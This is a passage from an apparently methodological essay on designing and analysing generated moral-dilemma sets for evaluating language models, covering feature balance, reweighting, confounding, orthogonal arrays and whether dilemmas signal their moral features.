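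A realistic spread suits researchers who want to predict behavior. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as an average over the joint distribution of the other features. Suppose permanence makes a model 40 percentage points more likely to choose the cautious option when the stakes are severe, but only 5 points more likely when they are minor. In a set split evenly between severe and minor stakes, the AMCE is 22.5 points. If 90% of real dilemmas have minor stakes, the average effect in use is 8.5 points. Each number is correct for its own mix of dilemmas, but a company that used the first to predict its chatbot's behavior would overestimate the effect by 14 points.

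Political scientists have run into this problem with real data. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed studies in which people choose between fictional profiles, such as two candidates for office, and found that 88% of the studies gave every level of each attribute the same probability. They reanalyzed one of these studies, in which being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's support (−0.09 percentage points). The even spread of attributes had produced many unrealistic candidates. When they weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. For presidential candidates, reweighting made little difference because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

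The same risk exists for dilemmas. An even spread over role, relationship and stakes could include many situations that almost nobody faces, and a model's behavior in those would count as much as its behavior in common ones. Features also occur together in real life, so a realistic set should have some total correlation. A set with lower joint entropy could be better for predicting a model's behavior.

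Nobody seems to have measured the features of the dilemmas that people bring to AI models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) includes 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, which researchers could label as a starting point. But people may post different problems on a forum from those they discuss privately with a chatbot, and an AI agent that manages a company's accounts will face different dilemmas from either. Researchers could compare a generated set with such a collection using a measure described by Cody and colleagues, the share of level pairs in one set that are missing from the other. If half the pairs in the forum posts never occurred in the generated set, the generated set would be a poor basis for predictions, however high its entropy.

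The reference distribution can also be hypothetical, and De la Cuesta and colleagues consider ones chosen to answer a theoretical question. For example, a hospital considering a model could define a mix of dilemmas with more severe harms and more professional duties than an advice forum would have.

When a set has to serve both purposes, it makes sense to give it even coverage and adjust the results afterward. In the example above, weighting the two effects by their real shares gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 points, and anyone with a different estimate of real use can substitute their own weights. Adjusting a set matched to real use toward even coverage is much harder, because weighting cannot recover combinations that the set does not contain. Adjusting afterward gives less precise estimates than drawing dilemmas from the target distribution, as de la Cuesta and colleagues acknowledge. With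 eight features, it also requires simplifying assumptions, such as that features interact only in pairs. A team that cares about only one use and has good data on it should match that use from the start.

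## What a skewed set cannot show

Reweighting works well when a set contains plenty of dilemmas with every combination of features, but a skewed set may have only a few about irreversible harm, or none about grave harm to a stranger. The skew can hide a feature's effect, change which value seems to take priority in a model's answers, or make two explanations impossible to tell apart.

### Rare levels and imprecise effects

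Suppose a researcher has 1,000 dilemmas and wants to know whether a model chooses the cautious option more often when a harm is irreversible. The standard error measures how far the estimated effect would typically be from the true one because of which dilemmas happened to be in the set:

- Standard error = s × √(1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of dilemmas at the two levels, and s is the standard deviation of the answers, about 0.5 if the model chooses each option about half the time. With 500 dilemmas at each level, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. With 50 irreversible harms and 950 reversible ones, it is 7.3 points.

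If permanence made the model 10 points more cautious, the evenly split set would produce a statistically significant result about 89% of the time, compared with 28% for the skewed set. Failing to find an effect in the skewed set is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores permanence. Nie and colleagues had only 62 moral stories, so they treat an effect as inconclusive whenever its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

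Asking the same questions more often does not solve the problem. Suppose the researcher puts each of the 50 irreversible dilemmas to the model 100 times. The model is cautious half the time overall, but the rate varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points for the average, but the correct figure is 4.3 points because the answers come from only 50 dilemmas.

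### Generalizing beyond the dilemmas in the set

Psychologists have warned about this mistake for decades. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with two possible titles for the same brain-imaging study. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but six words are weak evidence for it.

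Wolsiefer, citing a 1973 paper by Clark, explains that when an analysis ignores differences between stimuli (the words, pictures or stories that participants see), its results apply to other people only if they see exactly the same stimuli. A significant result may disappear when another team uses different but comparable stimuli.

Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend using several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows that ignoring variation between stimuli can seriously bias an analysis, and recommends mixed models, which estimate how much responses vary between stimuli as well as between people. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes the ability to generalize to new stimuli as the real advantage of such models over simpler tests.

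In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) applies the argument to moral psychology. One of his examples is a 2008 study in which words related to cleanliness changed how people rated moral dilemmas. The broad conclusion is that cleanliness makes moral judgments less severe, but a cautious one would cover only students at Plymouth and the particular 40 words and six dilemmas used. A later experiment with a slightly different procedure did not reproduce the effect. Yarkoni thinks researchers can justify the broad conclusion only after varying many such details.

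He also simulated 20 reaction-time experiments, each with 20 new participants. When the analysis ignored differences between participants, each experiment's confidence interval was so narrow that it excluded most of the other experiments' estimates. Two teams that each generated 50 irreversible dilemmas could likewise get estimates that fall outside each other's confidence intervals if they ignored differences between dilemmas.

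One of the 38 commentaries on Yarkoni's article argued that random effects, the part of a mixed model that allows for variation between people or stimuli, would not solve the problem. That doubt is reasonable for generated dilemmas, because a mixed model treats them as a random sample of all the dilemmas the researcher cares about. If a generator sets every irreversible harm in a hospital, the analysis can estimate how much answers vary between hospital dilemmas, but it contains no information about dilemmas involving banks or families.

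A narrow set is still enough for some claims. If a model reverses its answers to a handful of dilemmas when the two options swap places, this shows that it does not always judge by content. A researcher would need a much wider set to show that a model generally puts honesty above loyalty.

### Rankings that depend on the mix

The model described earlier picks honesty in 80% of low-stakes dilemmas and 40% of high-stakes ones. If the alternative is always loyalty, honesty ranks above loyalty only when low-stakes dilemmas make up more than a quarter of the set, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

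A larger set does not help if the mix stays the same. With 12,000 dilemmas, nine tenths of them low-stakes, the model would pick honesty 76% of the time with a standard error of 0.4 points. The ranking would look secure even though a different mix would reverse it.

A skewed set can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Imagine a model that ranks honesty first, loyalty second and care third when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, it ranks care first, honesty second and loyalty third. The generator happens to write mostly low-stakes dilemmas for one pair of values and mostly high-stakes dilemmas for another:

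| Values in conflict | Stakes in most dilemmas | Value the model usually picks |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and loyalty | Mixed | Honesty |
| Loyalty and care | Low | Loyalty |
| Care and honesty | High | Care |

The model chooses honesty over loyalty, loyalty over care, and care over honesty. No single ranking fits these choices, although the model follows a clear ranking at each level of stakes.

### Confounding in a test of seven moral principles

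*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. It avoids the false cycle above because it includes every pair of values at every level of severity.

The researchers used seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each one-sentence story described a violation of one principle, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers repeated all 21 in six blocks, from the most severe violations to the mildest. Five models had to choose the morally worse violation in each pair, with the two sentences in both orders. The researchers directly read each model's probability of answering "1" or "2", so they did not need repeated runs.

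This produced 60 sets of choices (5 models × 6 blocks × 2 orders). Wasson and colleagues tested the sets for transitivity, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C. They used three versions of the test because models answer with probabilities.

| What the choices had to fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with a probability of at least 50% for every pair | 36 of 60 |
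| One ranking, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the three versions in 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets. No model passed any version in all 12. Swapping the order of the sentences changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one of Grok's blocks, physical care fell from first place to sixth. The researchers ran every model without reasoning, so models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

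Once Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers call this agreement an artifact of averaging. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the 12 individual sets. The researchers also claim this about GPT-5.2, but their full results list its averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block.

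However, averaging the two orders can also reveal a real preference. Suppose a model picks one violation as worse 95% of the time when it comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. The average, 65%, cancels out the effect of position and is a reasonable estimate of a mild preference, but it poorly predicts the model's answer in either order.

Another problem with the averaged rankings is that severity still differs between principles within each block. People rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale, and physical care scored higher than loyalty in all six blocks. The table shows each principle's average rating over the six blocks and its place in the models' averaged rankings.

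| Principle | Average rating | GPT-5.2 and Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 3.15 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Emotional care | 3.00 | 5th | 5th | 6th |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4th | 4th | 4th |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7th | 7th | 7th |

Ranking the principles by these ratings alone would also put physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, that order matches the model's own except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. The models may give more weight to physical harm than to disloyalty, or they may just judge these examples of physical harm to be worse, as people do. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could reflect severity, principle or both.

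Liberty is the best evidence that severity is not the whole explanation, since all four models rank it well above its place in the ratings. But the researchers did not check whether models judge severity as people do. A model might think it much worse for a man to stop his wife from leaving home than the raters did.

Comparing violations from different blocks would help. The mildest violation of physical care, a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler, is rated 2.7. The most serious violation of loyalty, an American ambassador in Britain joking about how stupid Americans are, is rated 2.8. A choice between these two would hold severity almost constant, but no model had to make that choice because the violations are in different blocks.

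Even that comparison would involve only two sentences, because each block represents a whole principle with a single sentence. Its ranking is strictly a ranking of seven acts. The result could also depend on the severity chosen. Rottman and Young found that severity affects people's judgments of harm more than their judgments of impurity. If models' judgments follow the same pattern, physical care could outrank sanctity among grave violations but not among mild ones.

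The transitivity results do not have this problem, because they depend only on whether some ranking fits the choices, whatever the reason for it.

Confounding can make a feature appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half of a set of 1,000 dilemmas involve irreversible harms, and 90% of those harms affect many people, while 90% of the reversible ones affect one person. If a model is 20 points more cautious when many people are affected, and permanence makes no difference, it will still be 16 points more cautious on average about irreversible harms (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20).

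A researcher can remove this error by comparing only dilemmas with the same number of victims. This raises the standard error from 3.2 points to 5.3, because the comparison depends heavily on the 100 dilemmas with the unusual combinations. Without them, no analysis could separate the effect of permanence from the effect of the number of victims.

### Empty cells and interactions

An empty cell can prevent a researcher from measuring how two features interact, even when the researcher can estimate each feature's average effect. Researchers usually measure an interaction as the difference between two AMCEs. For example, *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) describes comparing the effect of a political candidate's income between well-known and little-known candidates. With two levels per feature, this calculation needs dilemmas in all four cells.

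Suppose a set of dilemmas, like MoralMoments, contains no grave harms to strangers. The table gives invented figures for how often a model chooses the cautious option.

| | Moderate harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Family member | 60% | 80% |
| Stranger | 50% | No dilemmas |

Severity makes the model 20 points more cautious about family members. Its effect for strangers could be anywhere from −50 to +50 points, because the missing figure could be anything from 0% to 100%. A regression without an interaction term would predict 70%, because it assumes that severity has the same effect for everyone, but that assumption cannot be tested with this set.

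Having only a few dilemmas in a cell is not much better than having none. With 1,000 dilemmas spread evenly over the four cells formed by two features, the standard error of the interaction is 6.3 points, twice that of a single feature's effect. If each feature splits 90/10 and the two are independent, the cells contain 810, 90, 90 and 10 dilemmas, and the standard error rises to 17.6 points. Even a very large interaction, of 30 points, could easily go undetected.

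Opposite effects cancel out in an AMCE, so a small AMCE does not rule out an interaction. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the example of an immigration experiment in which the average effects suggested little difference between countries of origin. Country of origin could still matter a lot for some kinds of immigrants, and checking for this requires data on each kind.

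### What reweighting can fix

Reweighting counts some dilemmas more than others, so that the results match a different mix of features. Each dilemma's weight depends on its level:

- Weight = target share ÷ actual share

To get a 50/50 mix from the set with 5% irreversible harms, a researcher would give each irreversible dilemma a weight of 10 (0.50 ÷ 0.05) and each reversible one a weight of about 0.53 (0.50 ÷ 0.95). This works well for results that depend on the mix. It would change the 76% preference for honesty over loyalty to 60%, which is what an evenly split set would give on average.

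The cost is precision. One irreversible dilemma now counts as much as 19 reversible ones, so the answers to 50 dilemmas determine half the result. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted dilemmas would be about as informative:

- Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526²), or about 190. Weighting leaves the standard error for the effect of permanence at 7.3 points, the same as 190 evenly split dilemmas would give. The 1,000 dilemmas were therefore equivalent to 190 evenly split ones for measuring that effect even before weighting.

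The effective sample shrinks quickly as more features are reweighted. If two independent features each split 5/95, reweighting 1,000 dilemmas to 50/50 on both leaves an effective sample of about 36. With three such features, it leaves about 7.

The same thing can happen to a set that began with an even spread. In the study of congressional candidates that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed, two thirds of the fictional Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, but only three of 296 real Republican legislators held either position. Weighting the fictional Republicans to match the real ones on this attribute alone gives almost all the weight to the remaining third, so the effective sample shrinks to about a third of its original size.

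Reweighting also magnifies labeling errors. With the labeler described earlier, only 53% of the dilemmas labeled irreversible involved irreversible harm. If a researcher reweighted that set so that dilemmas with the label made up half of it, about 27% of the weighted set would involve irreversible harm.

Reweighting is unnecessary when a feature has the same effect in every cell, as gender nearly did in de la Cuesta and colleagues' presidential example. But a researcher can check whether the effect is the same only in cells that contain dilemmas. Empty cells can't be reweighted either, because the formula for the weight would divide by zero.

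A researcher can fill the gap by adding dilemmas, and needs far fewer if they all involve irreversible harm. Adding about 290 of these to the skewed set would lower the standard error from 7.3 to 3.2 points. If the new dilemmas kept the 5/95 split, that improvement would take about 4,300 of them.

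## Generating dilemmas to a planned mix of features

Researchers can add dilemmas to fill the gaps in a skewed set, but they can avoid many of those gaps by planning the mix of features before a model writes anything. Editing one feature of existing dilemmas, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* does, works well for studying that feature. To control several features at once, researchers have filled in templates, crossed lists of properties, and set a quota for each combination.

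### Templates built from causal graphs

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built the OffTheRails benchmark from causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. When a harm is a means, one arrow runs from the action to the harm and another from the harm to the good outcome. When it is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome. When it is inevitable, an outside cause also has an arrow to the harm.

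The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 invents a character, an action, a good outcome and a harm. It does this separately for harms that are means and harms that are side effects.
2. For each of these, GPT-4 writes sentences that make the harm evitable or inevitable, and sentences in which the character either acts or fails to stop someone else.
3. The researchers join the sentences into eight versions of the scenario (2 × 2 × 2).

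Fifty scenarios therefore give 400 dilemmas. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while. In the inevitable version, a city mandate would close the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague is planning the renovation and Noor does not prevent it.

The first step needed separate requests because GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once. They also save work, since people need to check only the output of the first step.

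In the first of two experiments, 80 people rated harms and good outcomes from ten scenarios on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to pair mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with large benefits. People rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, but the large benefits only 0.69 points better than the mild ones. Asking for higher stakes on both sides may therefore have tilted the dilemmas against acting. People gave similar ratings to harms that were a means to the good outcome and harms that were side effects, so the two kinds were fairly well matched.

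In the second experiment, 100 people read only the mild versions. They rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible the character's behavior was and whether the character intended the harm. The table shows the differences in average ratings, with 95% credible intervals.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
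| Acting minus failing to prevent | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People were slightly less accepting of harms that were a means to an end or that would not otherwise have happened. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern. The positive 0.08 means people found acting slightly more permissible than failing to prevent the harm, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Fränken and colleagues describe this as no credible effect, although the interval excludes zero. The result is weak evidence about omissions in general, because every omission in these stories involves letting another person go ahead. The researchers suggest that this other person may have changed people's intuitions.

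The effect of means may also be small because some of the harms presented as means are side effects. The text about Noor describes depriving residents of the park "as a means" to improve it. By the test in the illustrative codebook, their loss is a side effect, because the renovation would still succeed if they had another park they liked just as much.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, described by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues in *Off The Rails* (2023), the template left the severity of each harm up to GPT-4. One story was about demolishing a historical building and another about killing a child. Severity strongly predicted how permissible people found the behavior, with a coefficient of −0.57, while the coefficients for the three planned factors were between 0 and 0.11. A template should therefore fix or vary every feature likely to have a large effect, even if the researcher is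 studying a different one.

### Crossed lists and a filter

Introspect-Bench, the benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π*, covers a wider range of situations than OffTheRails. It tests whether models can predict their own decisions, so it needs dilemmas without an obvious answer. Its designers crossed four lists:

| List | Levels |
|---|---|
| Moral conflict | Truth or harm; short term or long term; justice or mercy; individual or community; loyalty or truth; autonomy or paternalism |
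| Relationship | Stranger; intimate; transactional; adversarial; vulnerable |
| Setting | Medical; corporate; civic; domestic; technological |
| Complication | Uncertain outcome; unequal information; irreversibility; bad precedent; scarce resources |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations (6 × 5 × 5 × 5). This guarantees an even spread of requests, but some levels overlap. A sick daughter is both "intimate" and "vulnerable", for example, so two different requests could produce the same relationship. Separate lists for closeness and vulnerability would avoid this.

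Three models then judged the dilemmas: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each gave the probability that it would choose each option, and the researchers averaged five such answers per model. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

- Divergence = entropy of the judges' average probabilities − average entropy of each judge's probabilities

They kept dilemmas with a divergence above 0.2. If the three judges choose the first option with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.25 (using natural logarithms), so the dilemma passes. Probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% give about 0.13, which is too low. The filter would also remove a dilemma if every judge were split 50/50, because the divergence would be zero.

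Only 196 dilemmas (26%) passed, and the benchmark uses only these. Such a filter can easily distort the mix of features. Each complication began with 150 dilemmas. Suppose the judges usually agree to wait when a choice is irreversible, so that only 10% of those dilemmas pass, compared with 30% for each of the other complications. The set would then contain 15 dilemmas about irreversibility and 180 others, and irreversibility would fall from 20% of the set to 8%. The designers store the requested levels with every dilemma, so it would be easy to check whether the filter changed the mix in this way.

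A better procedure would be to write several dilemmas for each combination and keep the most disputed one. That would preserve the planned mix, but the results would still apply only to disputed dilemmas. Lee and colleagues found that models can behave differently on these.

### A quota for each combination

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) used quotas to build MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral stories. They crossed the type of moral concern with the social domain where it arises.

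The concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, which groups moral judgments under the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a positive and a negative side, such as loyalty and betrayal, which makes ten concerns. A story has either one concern or two from different foundations, which gives 50 options (10 single concerns and 40 pairs). The four domains are personal relationships, work, society and its institutions, and people or beings outside one's own group. Combining each of the 50 options with each domain gives 200 cells.

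Claude Opus 4.6 derived 52 themes from a dictionary that scores over 3,000 words by their association with each foundation. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 stories based on combinations of these themes. The researchers used the dictionary to reject 318 stories that had too few moral words or scored too low on the requested concern. They chose about five of the remaining stories from each cell, preferring those with the highest scores. Four cells, mostly involving sanctity, had only three or four stories left.

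This procedure preserves the mix better than filtering the whole set, because rejecting a story from one cell does not open a place in another cell. But the quotas control values and topics, not features such as reversibility.

The dictionary check is also limited because a story can contain the word "betrayal" without being about betrayal, and no word list could reliably show whether a harm is a means to an end or whether the victim can recover. Two experts checked 30 stories, but only to judge whether details added later were morally irrelevant, not whether each story matched its cell.

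### Covering every pair with 27 combinations

Generating dilemmas for every combination of feature levels is practical with 200 combinations but not with the 6,561 that eight three-level features produce. An orthogonal array is a much smaller set of combinations in which, for any two features, every pair of levels occurs equally often. For eight three-level features, 27 combinations are enough to include each of the 252 level pairs three times.

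In the array, the levels of each feature are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The array starts from all 27 combinations of a, b and c, the levels of the first three features. The other five levels are calculated from these by addition, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3. The table shows one possible set of rules and the combination they give when a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0.

| Feature | Rule | Example | Meaning |
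|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | a | 2 | Severe |
| Reversibility | b | 2 | Irreversible |
| Number affected | c | 0 | One person |
| Uncertainty | a + b | 1 | Likely |
| Relationship to the victim | a + 2b | 0 | Stranger |
| Role obligations | a + c | 2 | Duty opposes the option |
| Personal agency | a + 2c | 2 | Lets it happen |
| Intention | b + c | 2 | Side effect |

This example is close to Lena's option of keeping quiet about her friend's mistakes in the laboratory. The patient would have to be a stranger, and the text would have to make the loss of sight likely.

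Intention has only two levels in the illustrative codebook, so "side effect" is assigned two of the array's three numbers and occurs twice as often as "means". The array describes the harm of only one option. Planning both options requires 16 features, but an array of 27 combinations can hold only 13. The next larger array has 81 combinations and can hold 40 features.

A generator can write many dilemmas for each combination. If 12,000 dilemmas were split evenly among the 27 combinations, each would get about 444. Ideally, every combination would cover the same topics, values and styles, so that differences in these aren't confounded with differences in the features.

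Because uncertainty in this array is calculated from stakes and reversibility, every severe, irreversible harm is "likely". Generating more dilemmas from the array does not add severe, irreversible harms that are certain or unlikely. If a model is unusually cautious about severe, irreversible harms, an analyst could mistake this interaction between stakes and reversibility for an effect of uncertainty.

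Choosing different rules would only move the problem. Estimating the average effects of eight three-level features takes 16 numbers (two per feature), and the interactions of all 28 feature pairs take another 112 (four per pair). With the overall average, that makes 129 numbers, and 27 combinations cannot determine them all. Larger arrays can do more, as long as no three features interact with one another:

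| Combinations | What occurs equally often | What a researcher can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Every pair of levels | Average effects, if no features interact |
| 81 | Every set of three levels | Average effects, even if pairs of features interact |
| 243 | Every set of four levels | Average effects and the interactions of all pairs |

Intention and evitability interacted in the Spanish study, so the smallest array is risky for research on moral judgment. A set of 12,000 dilemmas could use the 243-combination array, with about 49 dilemmas per combination.

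With a set that large, choosing every level at random for each new dilemma is simpler and works almost as well. It would include every level pair many times and would not exclude any combination of three or more levels by design. Arrays are most useful when each dilemma takes a lot of time or money, for example because experts have to review it. Twenty-seven combinations chosen at random would miss about 10 of the 252 level pairs, all of which the array includes.

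### Combinations that cannot exist

Both methods can specify impossible dilemmas. For example, if the highest level of stakes is death, 3 of the array's 27 combinations include a reversible death.

In this array, those three combinations are also the only ones in which a death is unlikely and the only ones in which the victim is a relative. Deleting them would remove five possible pairs along with the impossible one. The researcher could instead make the three deaths irreversible and add a combination with a less serious, reversible harm that is unlikely and affects a relative. This would keep all five pairs, but the array would no longer be perfectly balanced.

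Other combinations are possible but hard to write. The shortage of sanctity stories in MORPH-1K may be an example. A generator that has to include a minor, unlikely and irreversible harm to a relative may produce a strange story, and a model might respond to the strangeness instead of the features. For such cells, accepting a few good dilemmas and reporting the gap is better than filling the quota with bad ones.

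### Checking what the generator wrote

A model asked to write a dilemma with an irreversible harm may not include one. In the 2023 study by Fränken and colleagues, two team members checked whether the stories followed their assigned structure. One judged that 88% did, and the other 92%.

Small failure rates add up when a dilemma has many planned features. If each of eight features matched the plan 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 43% of dilemmas would match on all eight (0.9⁸). If both options had eight planned features each, only 19% of dilemmas would match on all 16.

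Someone therefore has to label the finished dilemmas without seeing the requested levels, using the checks described for model-assisted labeling. A dilemma that doesn't match the requested levels can still be useful under its actual labels. But the mismatches may follow a pattern. If a generator tends to soften severe harms to strangers, that cell will have too few dilemmas even though the researcher requested the right number. The researcher can fix this by calculating the mix from the new labels, requesting more dilemmas for the cells that fell short, and having those labeled too.

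### Tests that announce their moral features

A set of dilemmas can have the planned mix of features and still be too easy a test. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most dilemmas point out much of what is morally important, whereas in real life people first have to notice it themselves. Dilemma writers leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal", and end with an explicit choice. Readers also assume that whatever remains in the story matters.

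In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that almost all used material with the relevant features already highlighted. Only one gave models an unfiltered stream of information. Templates may make this problem worse. OffTheRails states that its character "faces a moral dilemma" and often writes the causal structure into the text with phrases such as "as a means to".

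Kilov and colleagues tested the objection in two experiments in 2025. The first used 12 published dilemmas, including three from OffTheRails. Six models and a group of people listed the morally relevant features of each dilemma, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without a scoring guide.

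For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove loaded language and add irrelevant details. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a home to see if it suits a cat. The children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug the volunteer. These details are mixed in with the weather, a passing train and barking dogs, and the word "neglect" never appears. This time, 586 people compared the answers.

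The researchers reported the results as log-odds. The table converts them into the chance that someone would prefer the model's list of morally relevant features to the human one, so 50% is a tie.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories with buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
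| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the second experiment, models that had earlier done as well as people or better did no better than people, and three did worse. The models were no worse than people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions, which suggests that they had trouble noticing what mattered. This experiment added professional philosophers, who did not do significantly better than other people.

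The experiments do not prove that burying the features caused the change, because the two sets contain different stories. A stronger test would use the same stories in both forms. All six models are now old, and their training data may have included some of the published dilemmas. The researchers chose the best human answer to each dilemma but used each model's first answer, which favored the humans in both experiments.

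The results for MORPH-1K are more encouraging. In 2026, Kilov and colleagues asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each story, with and without irrelevant additions (short emotional stories, extra details or an unrelated chat history). The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated stories.

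This does not fully answer the 2025 objection. The researchers chose stories with especially high scores for moral words, then added material around the original sentences without removing the loaded language. One story about a family tradition ends with the question of whether respect for family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean changing them. A model could ignore much of the noise and still find the moral concerns in sentences like that. The similarity measure also relies on embeddings, which can miss the difference between one victim and forty.

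### Burying features in longer stories

A researcher can test how much it matters to state the levels outright by writing some dilemmas in both forms. In the plain version of the bank dilemma, the text states that the applicant would lose three months' pay and could save it up again. In the buried version, the levels are the same, but the reader has to work them out from the applicant's wage, the size of the deposit and his steady overtime, which are mentioned in different places.

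If a model responds to reversibility in the plain version but not in the buried one, the model may have missed the feature or given it no weight. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the applicant could recover the money would help show which happened.

People may miss a feature buried in a longer story, so annotators need to confirm that the text still supports the feature's label. The extra details also must not introduce new features. For example, a sentence about the applicant's sick child would add atmosphere but also raise the stakes.

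Irrelevant text can change a model's answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional stories, such as an account of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral choices. Even when one option was clearly better, the unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by over 30 percentage points on average. Most effects on GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, were not significant. Every level of a feature should appear with the same extra text, so that the effects of the text can be separated from those of the feature.

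For a large set, it makes sense to keep most dilemmas plain and write a smaller, balanced sample in both forms. Plain dilemmas are easier to label and show how a model weighs a feature that is clearly stated. The paired sample would show how far those results hold when the model has to identify the feature itself.
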